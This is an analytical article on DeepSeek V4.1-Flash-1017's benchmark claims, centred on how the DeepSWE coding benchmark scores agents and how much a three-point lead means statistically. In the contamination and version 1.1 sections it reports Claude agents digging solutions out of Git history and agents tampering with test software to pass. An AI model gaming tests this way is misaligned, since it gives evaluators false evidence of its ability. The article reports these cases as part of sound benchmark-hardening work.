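# DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017: its benchmark scores and its cost-performance curve, and how to check them

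## What DeepSeek released and what it claimed

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is a large language model that takes in text and images and produces text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 17 October 2026 (hence the "1017") as an update of its small model, V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek also published the model's scores on eleven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models.

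DeepSeek's headline result is on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. DeepSeek reports that the new model solved 77% of them, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 5, from the US company Anthropic, and 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and did so at a much lower cost. DeepSeek sells access to the model and measured the model's score itself, so it is worth checking how it got these numbers before relying on them.

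### From the V4 preview to the October update

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, and the hedge fund High-Flyer owns and finances it. The company became widely known in January 2025, when its chatbot passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. It is also known for low prices and open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model on their own.

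DeepSeek's current line of models began on 24 April 2026 with previews of the smaller V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro, which DeepSeek called the most powerful open-source platform, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the finished versions to 31 July for V4-Flash and 13 August for V4-Pro. The July release is a precedent for the October one, which was the same sort of update. DeepSeek kept the preview's architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the stage that comes after a model has learned from a large body of text and that shapes how it handles actual tasks. This change lifted the small model past V4-Pro on independent tests, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported.

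V4.1-Flash itself came out on 10 September. On the launch page, DeepSeek (2026) described it as the smallest model in a new architecture family. DeepSeek also planned to retire the larger V4-Pro and send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported both the launch and the planned retirement. However, DeepSeek kept V4-Pro available "in response to user demand", so some customers evidently wanted the older model even though it scored lower on most of DeepSeek's own benchmarks.

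DeepSeek announced the October update a little over five weeks later, on a Saturday afternoon, in a series of posts on X, according to Deccan Chronicle's Bloomberg story *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). The update went live at once on DeepSeek's website, in its app and on its API, through which other companies pay to send requests to the model from their own programs. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) noted that the release builds on the existing V4.1-Flash and does not start a new model family.

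### The model

The October update changed the model's weights but not its design. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on one's own servers, lists the same architecture, configuration and tokenizer for both versions, so descriptions of the September version's design also apply to the October one.

The model has 552 billion parameters, plus another 196 billion in lookup tables that DeepSeek counts separately. It is nearly twice the size of V4-Flash but much smaller than V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. The model processes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word or part of a longer one, and it uses only 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Output uses more because it passes through all 40 of the network's layers, while input needs only the first 20. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on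 the September version, explains that DeepSeek chose this design because people now use such models with far more input than output.

The model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is 1,048,576 tokens. DeepSeek offers the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT license, which lets anyone download, modify and run them. Few individuals will do so, because the files take up about 511 gigabytes and the vLLM memory estimate is 614 gigabytes of graphics memory, which in practice means a server with several high-end chips.

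Customers who use the API instead had nothing to change. The prices and the model's name, `deepseek-flash`, stayed the same. This can mislead anyone who compares test results, because a program that called `deepseek-flash` on 16 October and again on 18 October reached two different models. The September weights remain available for download, and vLLM recommends them for reproducing earlier results.

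### How an agent uses the model

Most of DeepSeek's claims are about agents. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Because the model itself only produces text, it needs a harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools and runs it step by step.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The harness sends the model a description of the bug and a list of the commands it may use. The model outputs a command, perhaps to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model may then output an edit to the file or a command to run the tests. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit.

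By the fiftieth step, the model has received the original description fifty times. To avoid processing the same text again at each step, the provider stores the results of earlier processing and reuses them. Text handled this way is called cached input, and DeepSeek bills it at a much lower rate than new input. Even so, DeepSeek points out that these charges often make up a large share of an agent's cost because so much text is repeated. Much of the engineering in V4.1-Flash went into shrinking the stored results, which take about a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that V4-Flash needed.

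The harness also affects how well the model does. DeepSeek-AI ran the September version on DeepSWE in eight harness configurations, keeping the model, its settings and the tasks the same. The share of tasks solved ranged from 65.5% with OpenCode to 74.2% with mini-SWE. That nearly nine-point range is about three times the lead DeepSeek now reports over Claude Opus 5, so a DeepSWE score means little without the name of the harness.

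Reasoning effort has a comparable influence. Before it acts, the model can produce text in which it works through the problem, and the effort setting controls how much of this it does. For V4.1-Flash the setting is a number from 1 to 100, which the system places in the model's instructions. DeepSeek taught the model to respond to it during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to high rewards. Each attempt lost some reward in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens it used, up to a cap. The rate of this penalty, k, fell exponentially as the requested effort b rose:

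k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here k₀ is the rate at the lowest effort used in training, b_min, and τ sets how quickly the penalty fades. At low effort, a long chain of reasoning had to improve the result a good deal to outweigh the penalty, while at high effort the penalty was almost zero. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the September version's DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2% and used roughly 2.5 times the output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 scored nearly as high as 100 with less than half the tokens.

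The setting names stand for different values on DeepSeek's API and in vLLM. On the API, "low", "high" and "max" mean 50, 75 and 100. In vLLM, "low" means 25 and "high" means 50, so a test at "high" on one's own vLLM server differs from a test at "high" on the API.

### The claims

DeepSeek (2026) announced the update under the title *Wish-Driven Programming Made Real* and summed it up as "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs than the previous version". It called the combination "a Pareto improvement in performance and cost". A Pareto improvement makes at least one measure better and none worse, so DeepSeek is claiming that customers get better results without paying more.

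The claim is interesting only if the new model scores higher than the September version at the same cost, or matches its score at a lower cost. Shorter outputs alone would not be much of an achievement, because anyone could already get them from the September version by turning the effort down and accepting a lower score.

In the change log, DeepSeek went further and claimed "a new performance–cost Pareto optimum across multiple harnesses". This means that no other model in the comparison, including competitors' models, is at least as good on both score and cost and better on one of them. The new model could improve on the September version in both respects while a competitor's model did better still, so the claims of an improvement over the September version and of an optimum need separate evidence.

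DeepSeek's change log gives scores for both versions on ten of the eleven benchmarks. All ten rose, by between 2 points on ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, and 11 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. On the model card, the description that accompanies the weights, DeepSeek calls the release a "minor update" that "reduces task execution time and output length". It did not say by how much, as Riley (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*.

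DeepSeek kept the same tokenizer and prices, so a given text still comes to the same number of tokens, and each type of token costs what it did in September at the same time of day. If a task now costs less, the model must be using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of new input, cached input and output. An outsider with an API account can count both.

DeepSeek disclosed little about the training. In the announcement, it attributes better "end-to-end project development" to reinforcement learning with self-feedback, which presumably means the model's own assessment of its work fed into the reward. DeepSeek links this method to building whole projects from scratch, not specifically to the benchmark scores. The "wishes" in the title are requests for such projects, which 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*, explained as prompts with very little detail or reference material from which the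 model directly produces a working project. DeepSeek gave four demonstrations, including a 3D model of the Forbidden City and a racing game that runs in a browser. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such requests succeed.

DeepSeek also tuned the model for its own DeepSeek Harness and for Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy harnesses. It advises DeepSeek Harness users to upgrade to version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later. DeepSeek used a different harness, mini-swe-v2, for the DeepSWE test, so the 77% score does not measure what the tuning achieved, and CodeBuddy users may get better or worse results.

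### The table and the chart

The announcement's evidence is a table of benchmark scores and a chart of DeepSWE score against cost per task, which is the average bill for model use in one attempt at one task. DeepSeek published both as images. This hardly matters for the table, because the change log repeats the new model's eleven scores as text, with notes on some of the harnesses, and the September technical report gives the DeepSWE scores of the two American models, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

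The announcement doesn't list the costs plotted in the chart, so any cost quoted from it is an estimate read off the axis. According to its caption, the chart shows pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass the benchmark's checks, for one harness, mini-swe-v2. DeepSeek claims an optimum across "multiple harnesses", but the announcement has no chart for the others.

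## How DeepSWE produces a score

DeepSWE measures how often a model, working alone, can make a substantial change to an existing program. Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, released it on 26 May 2026. The benchmark has 113 tasks for 91 open-source projects. TypeScript, Go and Python account for 103 of the tasks, and JavaScript and Rust have five each.

### One task from start to verdict

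One task in the public set, Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026), is called `sqlite-utils-safe-import-checkpoints`. Sqlite-utils is a Python tool for loading data into SQLite databases. As the name suggests, the task is to add checkpoints to imports, presumably so users can return to an earlier state if an import goes wrong.

The agent starts with a copy of the project and a written instruction. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an outside inventory of the original task files, reports that half of the instructions have 273 words or fewer. They describe what the new feature should do, and the agent has to work out which files to change. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), one of Datacurve's founding engineers, explained that the company wanted requests like those one engineer would give another. Some still hint at a method, because otherwise the agent might make no progress. The reference solutions,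 which each task's author writes, are much longer than the requests, with a median of 612 added lines of code.

The agent works in a container, a sealed environment that holds the project and the software it needs. The container has no general internet access, so the agent can't search for a solution. But the model usually runs on a provider's servers, and the harness has to reach it. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the guide to version 1.1, explains that the company's test program, Pier, therefore allows only the connections the agent needs.

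As in any agent run, the agent now works through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. It might open the import code, edit it and run the project's existing tests. It may also write new tests, which the instruction neither requests nor forbids. Stronger models wrote new tests in most of the attempts Datacurve examined. The eight models on the June leaderboard averaged between 70 and 149 steps per task.

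When the agent finishes, it commits its changes, saving them in Git, the system that records a project's versions. Pier extracts these commits as a patch, a list of the lines added and removed, and applies it to a clean copy of the project in a fresh container, so any uncommitted changes are lost.

Two sets of tests then run in the fresh container. The project's own tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything, and the task author's tests, which the agent had no access to, check the new feature. Tasks have between 1 and 192 of these hidden tests, with a median of 38. The attempt passes only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that passes 37 of 38 hidden tests fails. Pier also records the fraction of tests passed, but this doesn't count towards the score.

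This strict scoring penalizes incomplete work. For example, an agent asked for a feature that works both synchronously (the program waits for it) and asynchronously (the program carries on meanwhile) may build only the synchronous version. Shi reported such omissions in about two-thirds of the Claude attempts that Datacurve examined.

The hidden tests are meant to be flexible about everything else. They check the program's observable behavior, so an agent can choose its own names for internal functions and organize the code differently from the reference solution.

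### Why Datacurve wrote new tasks

Many older coding benchmarks reuse changes that programmers have already made to open-source projects. The solutions are on the web, often with the tests and discussion, and may end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may score well because it remembers the answer, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would do on new work. In February 2026, OpenAI gave contamination as one reason for dropping the widely used SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

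An agent may also find the answer during the test if the project's Git history includes a later version with the finished change. Shi reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a solution this way in 25% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. These figures come partly from SWE-Bench Pro and include tries that failed.

Datacurve therefore pays open-source engineers, through competitions and bounties, to write new tasks that have no public solution. Many of these engineers maintain the projects used in the tasks, so they know what a realistic request looks like. Datacurve also searched the 91 projects for later changes resembling its tasks and had found none as of 5 June.

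This protection weakens with time. Datacurve published the tasks in May with their tests and reference solutions, so a company that has trained a model since then could have included them, deliberately or by collecting code from the web. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 almost five months later. There is no sign that DeepSeek trained on the tasks, but their being new in May doesn't rule it out for DeepSeek or for any competitor with a recent model.

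### From verdicts to a percentage

Datacurve runs each configuration, meaning a model at one effort setting, through the whole set four times. That makes 4 × 113 = 452 attempts. The headline score is pass@1, which Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard data, defines as the share of scored attempts that pass:

pass@1 = passed attempts / (all attempts − excluded attempts)

If a model solves the sqlite-utils task in two of its four attempts, it gets half the credit for that task under pass@1. Pass@4 gives full credit if any of the four attempts passes, so the two measures can rank models differently. In Together AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026), a test by a company that sells access to models, GPT-5.6 Sol led on pass@1 by 72.7% to 62.8%. DeepSeek's V4-Pro led on pass@4 by 88.5% to 85.8%, because it solved three more tasks at least once. Pass@1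 is more useful for someone who wants a task done on the first attempt.

An attempt counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time or fills the model's context window. Datacurve excludes an attempt if the provider's service breaks down, since an outage has little to do with the model's ability. This happened when a US government directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 partway through the tests. Datacurve lost 73 of 2,260 attempts and calculated the scores from the rest.

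The time limit is harder to apply fairly. The original task files gave the agent 90 minutes. Datacurve has stopped publishing attempt times because they depend so much on the host machine and on how busy the provider is. Those same conditions can make a slow attempt exceed the limit and fail. A developer testing its own model can presumably arrange for fast servers, which an ordinary customer can't.

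### One simple harness for every model

All scores on Datacurve's leaderboard come from mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness that gives the model a command line and little else. Anthropic and OpenAI have more elaborate harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. If each model ran in its maker's harness, a difference in scores could come from the model or the harness. Running every model in the same harness makes the model the main thing that varies.

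A single harness may suit some models better than others. Datacurve claimed that mini-swe-agent "matches or beats every native harness at comparable token cost", but it compared only three model families on ten tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, objected that a single run on ten tasks, without error margins, can't support the claim. The written notes to Shi's talk also call the comparison a small pilot.

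Later evidence on how much the harness matters is mixed. *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over mini-swe-agent on SWE-sweep, a benchmark from researchers at Meta, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere in which agents have to find bugs without hints. However, the best model fixed only 9.5% of the bugs, which makes any benefit from a better harness hard to detect. In DeepSeek's own tests of the September version, by contrast, the score depended heavily on the harness and was highest with mini-SWE.

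So the leaderboard's choice of harness happens to suit DeepSeek's model. It may suit Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol just as well, but a score from mini-swe-agent doesn't measure what those models would gain in Claude Code or Codex, where many customers use them. The mini-swe-v2 that DeepSeek used is presumably the second version of mini-swe-agent.

### What version 1.1 changed

Datacurve revised the benchmark in June 2026 and described the changes in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). The revision kept the same tasks but added the separate container for grading. An agent can no longer earn a pass by tampering with the test software in its own container, because only its patch leaves that container. The tests now produce a report that lists each required test by name. If an agent's code makes the test run stop early, the missing tests appear as failures.

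Datacurve also removed later commits from the Git history, fixed tasks in which changes to outside software had caused problems, and took out some flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably on the same code. It then ran ten configurations again:

| Model and effort setting | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 58% | 59% |
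| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 47% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 28% | 37% |

Datacurve emphasized that most scores moved by only a few points and that the order at the top stayed the same. Further down, GPT-5.4 at xhigh went from eight points ahead of GPT-5.5 at medium in version 1 to two points behind it in version 1.1. Some of these shifts may be chance, since the agents made new attempts. Even so, a three-point difference between a version 1 score and a version 1.1 score could come entirely from the change of version.

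Scores for the same version of DeepSWE can also come from different harnesses. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.0* warns that xAI's published score for Grok 4.5 comes from a run in which each model used its provider's harness, so it shouldn't be compared with the scores on Datacurve's leaderboard. DeepSeek's figures are for version 1.1.

### How often the tests are wrong

A test can reject a correct patch, perhaps because it requires a detail that isn't in the instruction, or accept a faulty patch because it doesn't check the broken part. To estimate how often this happens, Datacurve used human experts and an AI judge to review agents' attempts at DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. The judge is a language model that assesses whether an attempt meets the request. Datacurve reports that the judge's assessment differed from the test result on 1.4% of DeepSWE attempts and 32% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts.

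At that rate, the judge would dispute about six of the 452 attempts behind a leaderboard score. The number of actual errors may differ, as the notes to Shi's talk point out. The judge may be wrong when it disagrees, and the judge and the tests may both miss the same fault. Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since it was comparing its own product with a competing benchmark.

OpenAI separately audited SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, based on one review by AI agents under human supervision and another by human annotators. This figure isn't directly comparable to Datacurve's 32%, because OpenAI counted tasks and Datacurve counted attempts, and a broken task can still produce the right verdict on a plainly bad patch. The audit supports Datacurve's criticism of SWE-Bench Pro but isn't evidence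 about the accuracy of DeepSWE.

Kim's audit tested DeepSWE five days after its release by applying each task's reference solution and running the hidden tests. This required no AI model and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 solutions failed, which Kim traced to a missing piece of software on the test machine. After that was fixed, four still failed, even when Kim ran each one alone: `langchain-request-coalescing`, `narwhals-rolling-window-suite`, `prometheus-transactional-reload-status` and `skrub-duration-encoding`.

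Kim didn't establish the cause but suggested a broken task, a flaky test or a change in the surrounding software. If the four tasks were impossible for all models, every model would lose up to 3.5 points and the gaps between them would hardly change. Flaky tests would be worse for comparisons, because they could fail one model and pass another by chance.

Datacurve doesn't appear to have replied to Kim directly. About two weeks later, in its post on version 1.1, it reported fixes for two of the causes Kim had suggested, flaky tests and changes in outside software. The post doesn't mention the audit, so it is unclear whether the fixes covered these four tasks.

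Another way to look for trouble is to ask whether the verdicts follow a consistent pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* analyses 36,289 results with a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing:

p = σ(θ − z + c)

Here p is the chance of a pass, θ is the ability of the model under test, z is the difficulty of the task and c is an offset. The function σ converts the total into a probability. The lab fitted the formula to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. For a randomly chosen pair of one passed and one failed attempt, the formula assigned the higher probability to the pass about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

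The verdicts are therefore far from random. But part of this success must come from the tasks, since some are much harder than others for every model. The analysis also doesn't separate hard tasks from faulty ones, because the formula gives a task a high difficulty even if its test wrongly rejects almost every patch.

### What the score leaves out

The tests check whether the code works, but not whether it is clear, repeats code the project already has, or would be easy for another programmer to change. Datacurve's contributors consider whether a task resembles a change that a project might accept, but no maintainer reviews the agent's patch. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) combines tests of correctness with several measures of code quality based on the project's conventions.

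The agent also works without a human, so it can't ask what an ambiguous instruction means, and nobody corrects it halfway through or requests changes to the finished patch. For a programmer who works back and forth with a model, those exchanges may matter as much as whether the first attempt passes.

Finally, DeepSWE covers a narrow range of work. Of its 113 tasks, 106 require a new feature and four require a bug fix. Shi acknowledged that finding bugs and reorganizing existing code take up much of engineers' time and are underrepresented in the benchmark. Skill at one kind of work may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol solves nearly three quarters of DeepSWE's tasks, but in SWE-sweep, where it had to find bugs before fixing them, it fixed 4.7% of them.

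## Judging the three-point lead

DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so V4.1-Flash-1017's score of 77% means it solved about 87 of them, compared with about 84 for Claude Opus 5 (74%) and 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol (73%). DeepSeek's lead is about three tasks over Claude Opus 5 and four or five over GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that makes V4.1-Flash-1017 the better model depends on how much such scores vary by chance and whether all three come from the same test.

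### How much of a score is chance

People who choose a coding model care about their own work, and the 113 tasks are only a sample of the work they might have. Another 113 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If a model makes one attempt at each of n tasks, the tasks are independent and a share p of the attempts passes, it is

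SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 4.0 points for a score of 77% on 113 tasks and 4.1 points for 74%. The gap between the scores is less certain than either score because both can be off. Its standard error is √(4.0² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 8 points in favor of Opus 5 to 14 points in favor of DeepSeek's model. If the two models were equally good, about 60% of such comparisons would still show a gap of at least three points in either direction.

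A larger benchmark could settle the matter, but it would have to be much larger. Suppose the models' true pass rates are 77% and 74%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of tasks needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The answer is about 3,200 tasks, or roughly 3,300 with a standard correction for counting in whole tasks. That is nearly 30 times the size of DeepSWE.

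### What repeated runs and shared tasks change

These figures are too pessimistic in two respects. Testers run each task several times, and the models all attempt the same tasks.

Repeated runs help because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging over k attempts per task reduces this part of the error, but it can't make the sample of tasks any larger:

SE = √((T + R/k) / n)

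T is the variance from some tasks being harder for the model than others, and R is the variance from chance on a given task. They add up to p(1 − p).

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on pass@1 and 85.8% on pass@4 in the Together AI test, which gives a rough idea of how much of the variance comes from the tasks and how much from chance. Pass@4 would have been over 99% if every task had been equally hard for the model, and 72.7% if chance had played no part. If pass rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, as is commonly assumed, about 60% of the variance comes from the tasks and 40% from chance. With that split, the standard error of a 77% score falls from 4.0 points with one run to 3.3 with four and 3.2 with eight, and no number of runs would bring it below 3.1.

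This also explains why the intervals on Datacurve's leaderboard look so narrow. In *DeepSWE v1.1*, most are between ±2 and ±4 points, with extremes of ±1 and ±6. Epoch AI describes them as run-to-run intervals, which means they show how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores 59% ± 2%, but the interval would be closer to ±8 points if it also accounted for the choice of tasks. The intervals are also rough, since an estimate of scatter from only four runs can easily be too small or too large.

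Run-to-run error is the right measure if you only want to know which model does better on these 113 tasks. On the same 60–40 split, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about ±3.5 points with four runs each and ±2.5 with eight, so a three-point lead would exceed the margin only with eight runs. DeepSeek's chart caption doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 77%. The company ran each task eight times when it compared harnesses in September, and it may have done so again.

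Comparing the models task by task helps more. If their results were unrelated, models scoring 77% and 74% would get different results on about 42 of the 113 tasks. Real models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so they differ less often. Suppose they differed on only 15 tasks, with DeepSeek's model succeeding on nine and Opus 5 on the other six. Only those 15 tasks would be evidence of which model is better, and the standard error of the difference would drop from 5.7 points to √15/113, or 3.4 points. At that rate of disagreement, about 1,150 tasks would be enough to detect a three-point difference.

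But even with pairing, a single run can't show that a three-task lead is more than chance. In the best case for DeepSeek, its model solves everything Opus 5 solves and three tasks more. If the models were equally good, each of those three disagreements would be a coin toss, and all three would go to the same model a quarter of the time. For a five-task lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, even if Sol solved nothing that DeepSeek's model missed, the equivalent probability would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

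A proper paired analysis needs the results for each task. Datacurve lets visitors browse every attempt behind its leaderboard, but DeepSeek's announcement reports only overall scores.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

The calculation so far assumes that all the models took the same test. That is uncertain, because DeepSeek hasn't made clear who tested the two rivals.

Both rivals' scores already appeared in DeepSeek's September table, so the company evidently carried them over. DeepInfra, a company that sells access to open models, reproduces the September model card. The card describes in some detail how DeepSeek tested its own model, but it doesn't give the source of the rivals' scores or the effort settings used for them.

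The zeros in 74.0 and 73.0 may mean that the scores were copied from Datacurve's leaderboard, which displays whole percentages, into a table with one decimal place. DeepSeek seems to have done this before. In the July table, which NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 flash 0731* reproduces, Claude Opus 4.8 has 58.0% on DeepSWE, and the leaderboard's figure for version 1 was 58%. The leaderboard's usual 452 attempts also can't produce exactly 74.0%, since 334 passes give 73.9% and 335 give 74.1%. The 74.0% must therefore be rounded to a whole percentage or come from a different number of scored attempts.

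However, eight attempts per task could produce both 74.0% and 73.0%, so DeepSeek may have run the two models itself. It also did not take every rival's score from the leaderboard. The September table lists Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 67.5%, but its leaderboard score on 22 September was 68.5%. The leaderboard figure comes from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a collection of published scores with notes on their origin.

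The September table also gives the older V4-Flash 54.4% on version 1.1, the same score as in the July table. DeepSeek used its own harness in July, but the September card specifies mini-SWE for DeepSWE. The match could be a coincidence, but more likely DeepSeek reused the July score, in which case that row mixes results from different harnesses.

Other published scores for the same models differ by as much as the lead itself. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a competing model, includes all three in its comparison. LLM Reference also lists scores from OpenAI and Anthropic that apparently belong to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5:

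| Model | DeepSeek | The model's own developer | *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 77.0% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 68.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | 72.7% | 70.6% |

DeepSeek's model comes first in every column, which counts in its favor. DeepSeek also used the highest of the three available scores for each rival. It could have inflated its lead to eight points by citing Anthropic's 68.8%.

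The Sage report gives the new model 73.9%, about three points below DeepSeek's figure and slightly below what DeepSeek reported for the September version. The Sage table doesn't give a version number for DeepSWE, so the two scores may not come from the same test. If they do, using Sage's score reduces the lead over Opus 5 to 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks.

### Whether the harness and the effort match

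If DeepSeek's mini-swe-v2 is the second version of mini-swe-agent, it matters which version the leaderboard used. Results from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, according to SWE-bench, an older benchmark that uses the same harness. In 1.x, the model writes its command as ordinary text, and the harness extracts it. In 2.x, the model uses tool calling, a structured format that developers train their models to produce. A model that is good at one may be worse at the other.

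The leaderboard probably used 2.x too. SWE-agent, the project that develops the harness, had released version 2.3.0 by 22 May 2026, four days before Datacurve released DeepSWE. Datacurve names only "mini-swe-agent", without a version. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported using 2.4.5 for its own model in October, so "v2" covers several releases, but these probably differ less from each other than 1.x does from 2.x.

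It is harder to tell which harness was used for the rivals' scores, because that depends on where DeepSeek got them. If they come from the leaderboard, all three models probably ran in much the same harness. Otherwise, the harness alone could account for three points, since the September version's score varied widely between harnesses.

A difference in reasoning effort could also account for the three-point lead. LLM Reference records the 77% as a result at maximum effort. Anthropic's scores for what appears to be Opus 5 run from 57.7% at low effort to 68.8% at maximum, an 11-point range, so a rival tested one setting below its maximum could easily score three points lower. The high scores in DeepSeek's table make a low setting unlikely, but they don't show that both rivals ran at maximum effort.

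### The choice of rivals

By 17 October, when DeepSeek announced its model, other models had overtaken Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on published DeepSWE scores. Meta had reported 79.0% for Muse Wonder Full and 78.8% for Muse Wonder by 12 October, and Google's 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon was public by the day of DeepSeek's release. If the table had included these three models, DeepSeek's would have ranked fourth.

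There are reasonable grounds for leaving them out. The October release was a minor update, and keeping September's rivals makes it easy to see what changed. Five days is also little time to add a competitor, and Google's score may have appeared too late to include. Meta's result isn't clearly comparable, because LLM Reference has no record of the harness. Google used mini-swe-agent, with its model at the highest thinking level, so Gemini 4 Argon is the better match for DeepSeek's test.

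DeepSeek left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although the model's leaderboard score of 74.1% was already available on 22 September. That score came from Datacurve's own test in the standard harness, so its origin is clearer than that of either score DeepSeek used. The omission gained DeepSeek little, because its lead over GPT-6 Astra would have been 2.9 points, practically the same as its lead over Opus 5.

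The error calculation also applies where DeepSeek trails. Muse Wonder Full's two-point lead, about two tasks, doesn't establish that Meta's model is better. By November, the ten highest scores in LLM Reference's list ran from 73.7% to 79.0%, a range smaller than the 5.7-point standard error for a single-run comparison of two models. The order within this group is weak evidence of which model would do best on a new set of tasks, especially as the scores come from different testers and several harnesses.

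### What the lead supports

DeepSeek's result is good evidence that the new model belongs in this group. If the scores are comparable, even the wide interval from the single-run calculation makes it unlikely that the model is more than about eight points worse than Opus 5. In the 15-disagreement example, that limit would be about four points. For a customer who wants a cheaper model of roughly the same ability, belonging to the group matters more than which model is ahead. That conclusion also depends less on the exact score, since the model would still be in the group at 73.9%.

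Comparing the new version with the September one is cleaner than comparing it with the American models. DeepSeek tested both versions itself at maximum effort, and they have the same design, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the new weights. The score rose from 74.2% to 77.0%, or from about 84 tasks to 87. If DeepSeek again made eight attempts per task, the new version passed about 25 more of its 904 attempts, and the 2.8-point gain is just outside the ±2.5 points that run-to-run chance would explain.

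The size of the gain is uncertain. DeepSeek called the harness "mini-SWE" in September and "mini-swe-v2" in October. These are probably two names for the same program, but a newer version of the harness could have contributed to the rise. Selection could also have raised the score, since developers usually test several candidate versions of a model before a release. If DeepSeek chose this one partly for its DeepSWE score, it will have tended to pick a version that was lucky in the test, and a fresh run would probably score a little lower.

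Still, the scores also rose on the other nine benchmarks with results for both versions, so a real improvement is more likely than a lucky run. The September version scored 74.2%, already level with Opus 5 in DeepSeek's table. The updated model can probably solve a few more tasks, but 113 tasks are too few to show that it has overtaken Opus 5.

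## Reading the rest of the benchmark table

By Riley's count, Claude Opus 5 outscores V4.1-Flash-1017 on seven of the eleven benchmarks in DeepSeek's table. V4.1-Flash-1017 leads on the other four: DeepSWE (the result that made headlines), Automation-Bench, Agents' Last Exam and Apex Bench. *实测DeepSeek最新模型* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the model placed first on four benchmarks. These must be the same four, so GPT-5.6 Sol didn't beat it on any of them either.

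### What the tests ask

Besides DeepSWE, the new model leads mostly on tests of agents doing office or professional work. Automation-Bench tests whether an agent can carry out business workflows across several applications. Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks from professional work. It's less clear what Apex Bench measures, because one well-known test called Apex consists of competition mathematics and another of professional tasks, and the text of DeepSeek's announcement doesn't describe the one it used.

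Three of the tests on which Opus 5 leads are about software:

- Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks an agent to complete varied multistep jobs on a command line.
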